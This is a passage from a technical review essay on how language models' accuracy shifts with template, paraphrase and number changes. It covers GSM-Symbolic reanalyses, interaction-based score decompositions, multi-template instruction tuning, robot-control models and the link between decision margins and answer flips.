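Form and content are easier to separate in mathematics problems, because a program can change the names and numbers without changing the solution steps. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K dataset into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points.

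For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was in the upper part of the range for the variants. When the variants changed only the names, accuracy on the originals was close to the middle of the range. Most of the drop came when the numbers changed, which usually changes the answer, so most of it isn't brittleness to superficial changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match problems to solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

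Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the same models again and found a simpler explanation for part of the drop. The numbers in the variants tend to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. For each model, they estimated

$$\ln \frac{P}{1 - P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u_t$$

where $P$ is the probability of a right answer, $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ is the difficulty of the template. The term $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem. Without $\gamma$, the difference between originals and variants was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models. Including it removed the significance in half of those.

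Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. A model that solves 80 of the 100 original problems has a standard error of 4 points on that score alone, so the test could miss a real drop of a few points, although matching each variant to its original makes a drop easier to detect. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in accuracy other than patterns learned from training data. Both models' accuracy dropped only when the worked examples in the prompt had the original wording, and larger numbers had little or no effect.

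In Mirzadeh and colleagues' study, accuracy fell most when they added a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. It fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. If nearly every number in the training problems had a role in the solution, the presence of a number would be a cue to use it.

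*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with the same version of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with added clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy again fell sharply on these. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. For example, it rejected a clause saying that officials later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, since this could well change the score. On the 117 problems that passed, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

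GPT-4o's drop also disappeared, so the difference came from the choice of problems, not progress since 2024. Many of the apparent errors were probably reasonable readings of ambiguous text. But the filter may have removed exactly the problems on which the cue works, because a clause that leads one model to use a number may also lead another to judge the clause relevant. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still close to zero, but Claude Opus had also written the clauses. The error on the kiwi problem is still a clear mistake, because small kiwis count toward the total. For these three models, the experiment rules out a general tendency to use any number that appears.

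### Splitting a score into the effects of word combinations

All these studies infer from a model's answers that it uses cues. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to identify which combinations of words an answer depends on and how changing the template affects these combinations.

The method hides words and records how the model's score changes. The score $v$ is the log-odds of the correct answer, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$. For a set of words $S$, the effect of the combination is

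$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|} \, v(x_{S'})$$

where $x_{S'}$ is the input with only the words in $S'$ visible, and $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. Suppose the score for that meaning is 0 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" and 3 with both. The effect of the pair is then 3 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 2.2, the part of the score that neither word contributes separately.

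Adding up the effects of all combinations of visible words gives back the model's score for any version of the input:

$$v(x_T) = v(x_\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T} I_S$$

Here $T$ is the set of visible words and $x_\emptyset$ is the input with every word hidden. The full method also includes combinations that have an effect if at least one of their words is present.

The researchers computed these effects for the words in multiple-choice questions and their options, under templates that differed in details such as capitalization and separators. In one example, a model had to say which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template flipped its answer from dogs to chickens, which would be a right answer if the question didn't contain "NOT". The effect of "lay" and "eggs" on the score of the right answer hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the effect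 of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Most combinations have almost no effect, so the comparison covers only the stronger ones. When the answer flipped, about half of these stronger effects reversed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most effects reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

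To compare 50 models, the researchers averaged the relative change of each effect. If an effect goes from $a$ to $b$, its relative change is

$$d = \frac{|a - b|}{(|a| + |b|)/2}$$

which is 0 for no change and 2 for any reversal of sign. The averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3. Instruction-tuned models were nearly always less sensitive than their base models, and larger models less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some, even when both used similar numbers of parameters per token. Worked examples in the prompt also helped, and for most models the first example helped most. The same four factors reduced sensitivity when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

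### Whether the effects describe the computation

The effects always add up to the model's score, but that isn't evidence that the model computes its answer from them. The proof uses only algebra and works for any function, even a table of random numbers. An input of $n$ words has $2^n$ versions, and the formula turns their $2^n$ scores into $2^n$ effects from which the scores can be recovered. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) calls such an explanation "faithful" if it can reconstruct the output for every set of visible words, which is a weaker claim than "faithful" makes in everyday use.

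A better argument is that the strongest 3% to 5% of the effects closely reproduced the model's scores, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. The scores therefore have a simple structure, but the model may still compute them differently. The study could have tested this by changing the hidden states that supposedly carry a given combination, as in activation patching, but it didn't.

The formula can also make the effects look more unstable than the model is. It computes the effect of $k$ words by adding and subtracting $2^k$ scores. If a new template shifts each score by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effect shifts with standard deviation $2^{k/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for two words and $16\sigma$ for eight. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that small noise in the output can strongly affect the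 results, especially for large combinations. The 50-model study found that large combinations were the most sensitive to the template, which may partly reflect this arithmetic. Many of the scores also come from questions with most of their words replaced by a mask token. The model has little information in these cases, so its scores may vary with the template for reasons that don't matter for the complete question.

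Despite these objections, the results show that a template does more than make an answer generally more or less likely. It also changes how the score depends on the words of the question. If a template only added a constant to every score, the constant would cancel out between the formula's plus and minus terms and the effects would stay the same, but they changed. This is compatible with reliance on surface cues, but it doesn't show that the unstable combinations are cues rather than parts of the meaning.

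### Three readings of a paraphrase test

An ordinary drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is just as hard to interpret. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 science questions from ARC, both in the original wording and as paraphrased by the other model. The answer choices stayed the same.

| Model and question set | Original (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
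|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ARC-Easy | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 89 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC-Easy | 84 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 75 | 69 |

The drops of 6 to 10 points could mean that the original questions contained surface cues that the paraphrases removed. The models might instead have memorized the questions, which have been public since 2018, and recognized them less well when they were reworded. Or some paraphrases might have changed a question's meaning. Navarro Carranza didn't check whether the questions were in the training data. He did review paraphrases by hand, and found that some added or left out information. The automatic checks only tested whether a paraphrase was long enough and different from the original.

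Imperfect paraphrases alone could account for a drop of this size. If one paraphrase in ten made its question unanswerable, a model with 90% accuracy would have to guess among four options on those questions. Its accuracy on them would fall to 25%, lowering its overall score by 6.5 points. Such an error rate is plausible, since the judge in Tran's small test rejected about a quarter of word edits.

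Right answers became wrong more often than the reverse, but this doesn't settle the matter either. All three explanations predict it, and a model that starts at 90% has nine times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. Two further tests would separate them:

| Explanation | New questions, written after training | Paraphrases that people have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Drop remains if the questions contain the same cues | Drop remains |
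| Memorized test items | Drop disappears | Drop remains |
| Imperfect paraphrases | Drop remains | Drop disappears |

For sentence pairs, the new items in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* provide the first of these tests, and the cues still mattered. The science questions lack such a test. Researchers running one would also need to name the cue in advance, as HANS did with word overlap. Otherwise, any remaining drop could equally come from unfamiliar wording or close decisions. For some changed answers, it is hard to think of a cue that could be responsible. For example, Llama's count of a repeated "apple" changed with the phrasing of the request, though no phrasing goes with one number more than another.

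## Instruction tuning on a narrow range of templates

A model can learn to use a template as a surface cue for the task. Suppose every training question about whether one sentence implies another ends with "True or false?" The model can then learn to compare the sentences when those words appear, instead of learning to recognize the task in any wording. As a result, the model may do worse when the same question is worded differently.

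### How training can tie a skill to a template

Instruction tuning directly rewards good answers only under the templates in the training data. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* that models with the same training score can therefore perform differently on new templates. Two models might respond identically to every training template, while only one follows a new template's request for a different answer format. Training does not favor the more flexible model. If a share $m$ of the prompts in use have the new template, and a right response scores $\Delta$ more than a wrong one, the models' average scores differ by $m\Delta$. For example, if right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and a fifth of prompts have the new template, the difference is 0.2.

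The proof shows only that training allows such a failure. Pretraining usually teaches a model that many wordings are equivalent, so an improvement under one template may carry over to others, and experiments are needed to measure how much of it does.

### Instructions that a model has not seen

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) compared new instructions with ones from the collections that developers had used to tune the models, such as "Pick one category for the following text". Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote the new set, which had 319 valid instructions for MMLU and for tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests.

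| Model | Familiar instructions (%) | New instructions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

The paper's text gives an average loss of more than five points, but the figures in this table average 3.8. The Alpaca models lost 14 to 16 points on classification with several categories, while most models lost less than a point on MMLU. The students' instructions for MMLU produced hidden states close to those of familiar instructions, which might explain the small loss there. Within the Flan-T5 family, the gap stayed about the same from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

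On seven BIG-bench datasets, the largest Flan-T5 model even did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one. The wrong instruction required the same kind of answer, such as a category. Because the question and its options often reveal the task anyway, the familiar wording may have helped mainly by indicating the form of the answer.

Models could also do better on familiar instructions because those instructions are better written. Testing Flan-T5 and Alpaca on both sets of training instructions would separate the two explanations, since neither model has seen the other's. If familiarity matters, each model should do best with the instructions it was trained on.

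### Adding templates to the training data

Sadrieh tuned four base models on 48 datasets to control which templates they had been trained on. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 11 test datasets contained different kinds of tasks, so both the tasks and the templates were new to the models. The main score was ROUGE-L, which compares the model's output with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

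Training on more templates helped the small models most on the test templates where they had scored worst. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) report in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* that Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.210 under its worst test templates after training on one template per dataset, and 0.363 after training on all of them. For Qwen3-0.6B, the score rose from 0.308 to 0.449. Five passes through the single-template data did not produce the same gain, so the extra training can't explain it.

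In the two small models, Sadrieh also varied the number of templates per dataset from one to an average of 6.3. As the number rose, average scores generally improved and answers varied less between templates, with most of the gain coming from the first few additions. The benefit was larger on templates that the models had seen in training, as the narrow-template explanation predicts. Choosing one good template was not a reliable alternative to using several, since the best single template for one small model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of datasets.

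Training on varied templates did not eliminate sensitivity to the template, however. Across the methods tested, the gap between the best and worst templates still ranged from 34% of the average score for Llama-3.1-8B to 57% for Llama-3.2-1B. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that several ways of training Llama-3.1-8B on multiple templates lowered its worst-template score.

### Templates that pull a parameter in opposite directions

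A gradient lists how the training error would change with each parameter, and training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. Sadrieh used the same questions to compute a separate gradient for each template, so any difference between the gradients came from the templates. For 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B and 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, at least two templates would move the parameter in opposite directions.

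Ordinary training averages these gradients, and opposing pushes cancel. Sadrieh measured the loss as

$$\text{cancellation} = 1 - \frac{\|\bar{g}\|}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{l=1}^{T}\|g_l\|}$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient for template $l$, $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient and $T$ is the number of templates. Cancellation is 0 if all templates give the same gradient and 1 if they cancel completely. It was 19.7% in the smaller Llama model and 17.5% in the larger one.

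These figures sound more dramatic than they are. The average cosine between two templates' gradients in the smaller model was 0.54, so the templates mostly agreed on the overall direction. For $T$ gradients of equal length whose pairwise cosine is $c$, the cancellation is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 + (T-1)c}{T}}$$

With five templates and a cosine of 0.54, this gives 20%, so the lost fifth is largely the same finding as the cosine. The 57% also depends on how many templates the researcher compares. If the gradients were normally distributed with a cosine of 0.5, the expected share of parameters with a conflict would be $(T-1)/(T+1)$ for $T$ templates, which is a third for two templates and two-thirds for five. A conflict also counts equally whether the opposing gradients are large or tiny.

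The conflicts were most common in the first layers and declined with depth. In the 8-billion-parameter model, their share was 23 percentage points higher in the first layer than in the last. This decline is plausible if early layers depend more on a prompt's form, as Sadrieh suggests.

Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES changes how training combines the gradients from different templates. It sets the fifth of each template's gradient entries that are smallest in magnitude to zero, finds the sign with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the entries with that sign. Suppose five templates give a parameter gradient entries of +4, +3, +2, −1 and −3. The plain average is +1. If the method sets the −1 to zero, the positive entries total 9 and the remaining negative entry is −3, so the method averages only the positive entries and gets +3.

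For each question, Sadrieh then calculated the variance of its score across templates,

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_l - \bar{s})^2$$

where $s_l$ is the score under template $l$, $\bar{s}$ is the average over the $k$ templates, and only questions that the model can solve under at least one template count. In the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a variant that drops entries at random roughly halved the average variance, to about 0.06. If answers were simply right or wrong, a variance of 0.06 would correspond to a question that the model gets right under 94% of templates. Twice that variance would correspond to 86%.

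A more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. Of the six highly variable COPA questions described earlier, the model trained with Prompt-TIES answered four the same way under every template, but it got one of those four wrong each time. The method also did little to narrow the overall gap between the best and worst templates. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's average score but lowered Llama-3.2-1B's.

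Other results fit the idea that conflicting gradients do harm. Among the ordinary ways of mixing templates, the one that usually worked worst was putting every version of a question into the same training batch, which brings the conflicting gradients together. But such a batch also contains fewer different questions, which could hurt too. The best arrangement remains unclear, since results in Sadrieh's thesis favor random shuffling, while those in the paper with Štefánik favor one template per batch for the worst-case score.

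Merging gradients lost its advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones, and suggests that merging does not work well with LoRA. But both large models used LoRA and neither small one did, so model size could equally be the reason.

### Why training for agreement did not carry over

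Developers can also penalize a model during training when its outputs differ between templates. A method called PPCL adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output probabilities under different templates to the training error. On new questions in the training templates, PPCL made the two Llama models' output probabilities more consistent across templates than any other method did. On new tasks, this advantage disappeared, and Llama-3.2-1B had less consistent probabilities with PPCL than with any other multi-template method.

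The penalty compares only the templates in the training data, so a model can satisfy it by learning that those templates are equivalent, without learning to recognize equivalence in general. The penalty also had little divergence left to remove on the familiar templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that any training on several templates already reduced the divergence by a factor of two to five.

CoIN, the contrastive method mentioned in the discussion of hidden states, had a different weakness. It compares states at the last token of the expected answer, after the model has read that answer, so the model can make two states similar by representing their common answer without representing the questions alike. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured alignment as the similarity between versions of one question minus the average similarity between different questions. At the end of the answer, alignment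 was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with the other methods. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering by itself, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03.

Sadrieh also tried aligning the states at the end of the prompt instead, using the two small models. Alignment rose from 0.21 in one model and 0.08 in the other to 0.61 in both, but the average score fell by 0.4 points in Llama and 4.4 points in Qwen. Answers to individual questions varied as much as before or slightly more. This is stronger evidence against the idea that similar states are enough, although Sadrieh did not tune the strength of the contrastive objective.

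Aissi and colleagues had more success with a contrastive objective in their text game, but they changed only the format, while Sadrieh also changed the task. Sun and colleagues also report gains from adding vectors to the prompt that are trained to make the states of equivalent instructions more similar. So alignment can help in some settings, but Sadrieh's results give little reason to expect it to help on unfamiliar tasks.

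### Robots trained on a few instructions

Robot-control models are often trained much more narrowly. They start from a language model that also accepts images, and learn to turn a camera view and a written instruction into movements. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested two of them in simulation. One, π0.5, turned on a stove in 100% of trials when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and in 2% when it was "switch on the hot plate".

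The word "plate" may have contributed, since plates are separate objects in some of these tasks. But that can't explain why, in another pair, "fire up the stove" succeeded 100% of the time and "turn on the stove" 6%. The frequency of the phrases in English can't explain it either, because "turn on" is surely more common.

Watts and Cui compared pairs of phrasings that differed by one edit. Success rates differed significantly in 44% of the pairs from tasks in π0.5's robot training, but in only 5% of the pairs from other tasks. Convoluted phrasing lowered success from 97% to 47% on trained tasks and made no measurable difference on the others (52% and 48%). Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 uses the instruction only where training has taught it to. If so, rewording had little effect on the unfamiliar tasks because the model was ignoring the instruction, not because it understood those tasks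 better.

They also write that robot-control models do not inherit the robustness of the language models inside them. Their study did not test those language models separately or establish what causes the sensitivity. Robot training may damage the language model, but *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a severe drop even in a robot model designed to change its language component as little as possible. Alternatively, the part that produces movements may have learned to respond correctly only to the hidden states of familiar instructions.

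An experiment with OpenVLA, another robot model, gives better evidence about the cause. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that developers train and test such models on the same ten instructions. Rewording an instruction lowered OpenVLA's success by 38 points. Further training on paraphrases eliminated this drop, while a matched control still lost 32 points. The improvement carried over to phrasings not used in that training, so the model had not just memorized a longer list. Narrow phrasing in training must therefore have caused most of the loss.

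Training on varied phrasing does not always make a model robust to rewording. The other model that Watts and Cui tested, a version of π0, had already trained on rephrased instructions. This raised its success rate on naturally worded requests by 20% in relative terms, but changing one word could still shift its success rate by up to 61 percentage points. The effect of rewording also varies between models and tests. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) measured success rates from 51% to 82% on one set of paraphrases. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the same set, compared with 97.6% on the standard instructions. Yet in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), π0.5 stayed within 5 percentage points of its original success rate when the researchers reworded an object's name.

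Chat models should be affected much less than robot models, because developers tune them on a far wider range of requests and they already learned to produce text in pretraining. A robot model has to learn a new kind of output from data that may contain only one instruction per task. The losses of 2 to 6 points in Sun and colleagues' tests are probably a better guide to chat models than the robot results, although the models they tested are old and small.

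### Reinforcement learning with one template

Many developers now follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. If every question comes in the same template, this stage can narrow a model's skill to that template again. Tang and colleagues tested two models that accept images, before and after such training. The table gives their accuracy averaged over seven sets of school, medical and legal questions.

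| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training template | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, varied templates | Qwen3-VL-8B, training template | Qwen3-VL-8B, varied templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.9 | 49.9 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| Trained with one template | 52.2 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Trained with five templates | 51.5 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 56.1 |

Before training, changing the template made almost no difference on average. Training with one template improved both models under that template, but when the template varied, the older model lost the whole gain and the newer one lost most of it. Training with five templates preserved more of the gain in the older model but not in the newer one.

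The reward may teach a model to use its training format every time. In the usual scheme, a response scores 1 if its answer is right and in the required format, and 0 otherwise, so a right answer in the wrong format scores the same as a wrong answer. When a new template asks for another format, the model may still use the old one. Some of the measured drop in performance could therefore come from right answers in the wrong format rather than failed reasoning.

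Aissi and colleagues found larger effects in their text game. Before reinforcement learning, none of the three small models they focused on won more than 45% of games. After training on one prompt format, the two Flan-T5 models won more than 90% of games in that format but did notably worse in the others.

The best-known template effect in this area occurs in Qwen's mathematics models, before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 38.2% when the prompt contained only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template, and 0.0% with the template that DeepSeek had used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. That template describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. Because the model could solve many of the problems without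 a template, its score of zero on nearly every set with DeepSeek's template suggests that it failed to give a usable answer.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the model on questions followed directly by their answers. The model would then have learned to answer without a template, and any template would make the prompt less familiar. They could not check this against the training data. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, answered questions more often with a suitable template. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports large template effects in Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that does not specialize in mathematics.

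Reinforcement learning largely removed the difference in a smaller version of the mathematics model, which reached about 40% from any of the three starting points when trained on suitable questions. But each run used only one template, so this shows that a model can learn a new template, not that it can then handle the others. The choice of template also matters more for some training methods than for others. *RLPR* (2025) reports that a method called VeriFree scored 8 points lower with one of three templates, while the paper's own method did about equally well with all three.

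### Tuned models compared with base models

The 50-model study of word combinations found that instruction-tuned models are nearly always less sensitive than their base models, the opposite of what we might expect if instruction tuning caused brittleness. Instruction tuning also helped models handle unusual tokenization.

The two sets of results measure different things. Suppose a base model scores 40% with template A and 10% with template B, and tuning on A raises these scores to 80% and 65%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, so the tuned model is less sensitive to the template, but it still does better with the one it was trained on.

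Comparisons with base models also depend on how well the base model performs. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiments, three of the four base models averaged below 0.1, often because they did not follow the prompt's format. A model that fails under almost every template can't show much of a gap between its best and worst templates. After single-template tuning, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.479, with a gap of 0.419. A wide gap can therefore appear because the model has learned to do the tasks under at least some templates.

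Qwen3-8B was the exception, with an average of 0.434 before tuning. With four worked examples in the prompt, it reached 0.660 without tuning, compared with 0.634 after single-template tuning. Much of what a strong base model learns from narrow tuning may therefore be how to respond, which it can also learn from a few examples.

A fair test of the explanation would measure the same model before and after instruction tuning, under both familiar and new templates. Aissi et al. and Tang et al. made this kind of comparison, but for reinforcement learning. In Tang et al.'s tests, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 2.1 points under the familiar template and 0.5 points under varied ones, so it became more accurate in both cases but also more dependent on the template.

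## Close decisions and answer flips

An edit changes a model's answer only if it changes which option has the highest logit. That depends on how far the edit moves the logits and how large the decision margin was beforehand. The same small change in the logits, whatever its cause, can therefore flip one answer and leave another unchanged.

### When a shift becomes a flip

Let A be the model's answer to the original prompt and B its nearest rival. The margin is $m = z_A - z_B$, which is positive because A leads. If an edit changes the two logits by $\Delta z_A$ and $\Delta z_B$, the new gap is

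$$m' = m + \delta, \qquad \delta = \Delta z_A - \Delta z_B$$

B overtakes A when $m'$ is negative, which means $\delta < -m$. The change in the gap must favor B and be larger than the margin. With more than two options, the same condition applies to each rival separately, so the third-place option can also win if the edit favors it enough.

Suppose that rewording a question shifts the gap by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of a flip is then $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The table assumes only two options.

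| Margin | Probabilities of A and B | Flip chance, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Flip chance, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% and 45% | 34% | 46% |
| 1 | 73% and 27% | 2.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 88% and 12% | 0.003% | 16% |
| 4 | 98% and 2% | practically 0 | 2.3% |

When shifts are small, about a third of rewordings flip an answer with a margin of 0.2, but only about one in 30,000 flips an answer with a margin of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. When shifts are four times as large, one rewording in six flips that second answer. The flip rate depends only on the ratio of the margin to the typical shift, so a high rate can come from close decisions or from large shifts.

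### Flips where the margin was small

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether confident answers are more stable. They gave three models each question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, in twelve templates. They measured confidence as the probability of the most probable token, averaged over the templates, and compared it with each question's PromptSensiScore, the measure of disagreement between templates that Liu and Chu also used.

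| Average confidence | Most stable questions (score below 0.15) | Most sensitive questions (score above 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| InternLM2-7B-Chat | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Confidence was highest on the stable questions in all three models, but the difference was small for Mistral. On questions with a score above 0.45, which means that a model was right under four to eight of the twelve templates, Mistral still gave its preferred token an average probability of 0.78, so many of its flips can't have come from near ties.

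The comparison also calculates average confidence and disagreement from the same twelve runs. A template that brings a question close to a tie lowers its average confidence and makes a disagreement more likely. Measuring the margin under one prompt and counting the flips under others would keep the two measures separate.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* tested six models on French multiple-choice questions with typing errors, missing accents or missing apostrophes. For each model, the researchers took the questions it had answered correctly before any edit and divided them into four equal groups by margin, the difference in probability between the top two options. If the margin had no effect, each group would contain about 25% of the answers that turned from right to wrong. The group with the smallest margins contained 63% to 73% of them for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and 83% to 97%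 for the other five models.

Most close decisions still did not flip. Under the heavier edits, Qwen3-32B lost 79 right answers, 74 of them in the group with the smallest margins. That group held about 680 questions, so roughly 11% of them flipped, compared with 0.25% of the questions in the other three groups. An edit changed the answer only if it shifted the model's preference toward another answer by more than the margin.

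*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The original model changed its answer on 74% of items when the researchers reworded the question, although it was right 78.7% of the time. Further training cut the flip rate to 13%. The researchers then used the entropy of the trained model's output probabilities to predict the remaining flips. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest when both answers are equally probable and falls as the gap between their probabilities grows.

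In a random pair of one item that flipped and one that didn't, the flipped item had the higher entropy about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers set aside the most uncertain fifth of the items, the flip rate fell from 12.1% to 5.7%, so about 60% of the flips were in that fifth. The margin was a good predictor here too, but it missed a substantial share of the flips.

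### Average scores and stability

If larger margins protect answers, we might also expect a model to be most stable on the tasks it does best. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report such a link and call it a scaling law. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times. Qwen-Plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Each instruction thus had eleven scores, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The best-fitting line was

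$$\mu = 93.6 - 1.083\,s$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.70, which means that differences in spread account for 70% of the variance in the means.

"Scaling law" usually refers to how performance changes with model size or the amount of training. Here each data point is an instruction, and one model wrote all the answers, so the result doesn't show that better models are more stable. Zhuo and colleagues found a counterexample on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where GPT-4o was more accurate than Llama-3-70B-Instruct (80% against 71%) but about twice as sensitive to the template (0.15 against 0.07). On problems that were hard for it, Llama tended to fail whatever the template, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some templates and failed under others.

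Part of the link between mean and spread is arithmetic. A mean close to 100 is possible only if nearly all eleven scores are close to 100, which leaves little room for variation. For scores between 1 and 100 with mean $\mu$, the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{(100 - \mu)(\mu - 1)}$. This limit is 9.9 for a mean of 99 and almost 40 for a mean of 80.

The choice of rewrites could account for much of the rest. Of the ten rewrites, two add irrelevant sentences such as historical trivia, two make the instruction vaguer, two add typos and broken layout, and four change the phrasing or style. Words such as "roughly" and "if applicable" can change the meaning of an instruction, so some of these edits are not superficial.

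Suppose that the model scores 93.6 on the original instruction and the four milder rewrites, and $d$ points less on the other six. The mean and standard deviation are then

$$\mu = 93.6 - \frac{6d}{11}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{30}}{11}\,d$$

and eliminating $d$ gives $\mu = 93.6 - 1.095\,s$. If $d$ varies between instructions, the points fall on almost exactly the line that Xie and colleagues found, even though the model handles every intact instruction equally well. Other patterns of scores could produce a similar line, so this doesn't prove that the damaged rewrites caused it. But a drop on some rewrites lowers the mean and raises the spread at once, and the reported correlation can't separate this from a real link between quality and stability.

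The scoring instructions add some spread because they required the judge to use the full scale and to give different scores to answers that differ only subtly. If the judge gave eleven nearly equal answers eleven different whole-number scores, the standard deviation of those scores would be at least 3.2. A better test would compare the score on the original instruction with the spread over only the four milder rewrites.

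Xie and colleagues also rewrote instructions to include technical terms and explicit directions, which reduced the spread in all six types of task. In programming, the mean score also rose, from 77.2 to 83.2. In creative writing, the spread fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean fell too, from 78.9 to 72.6. The new instructions were also more specific, and answers to a narrower request naturally vary less. For example, one base prompt asked for a function to sort a list, and the improved version specified QuickSort.

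### What moves the logits

The main objection to counting close decisions as a cause of brittleness is that margins show where flips are likely but don't explain what moves the logits. Every flip requires a shift in the logits large enough to erase the margin, whether the shift comes from a broken token, a rare phrase or a missing surface cue. The close-decision explanation adds only the claim that superficial changes cause shifts that are small compared with most margins.

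The French study offers a clue about the source of the shifts. Its researchers deleted each word they had edited and compared the results with those for the altered words. Over all questions, the right answer had a larger lead with the altered words than without them, so the models still got something useful from those words. But on the questions where answers had turned from right to wrong, the right answer's lead in the two smaller Gemma models was 1.0 to 1.5 points lower, on a logarithmic scale, with the altered words than with those words deleted.

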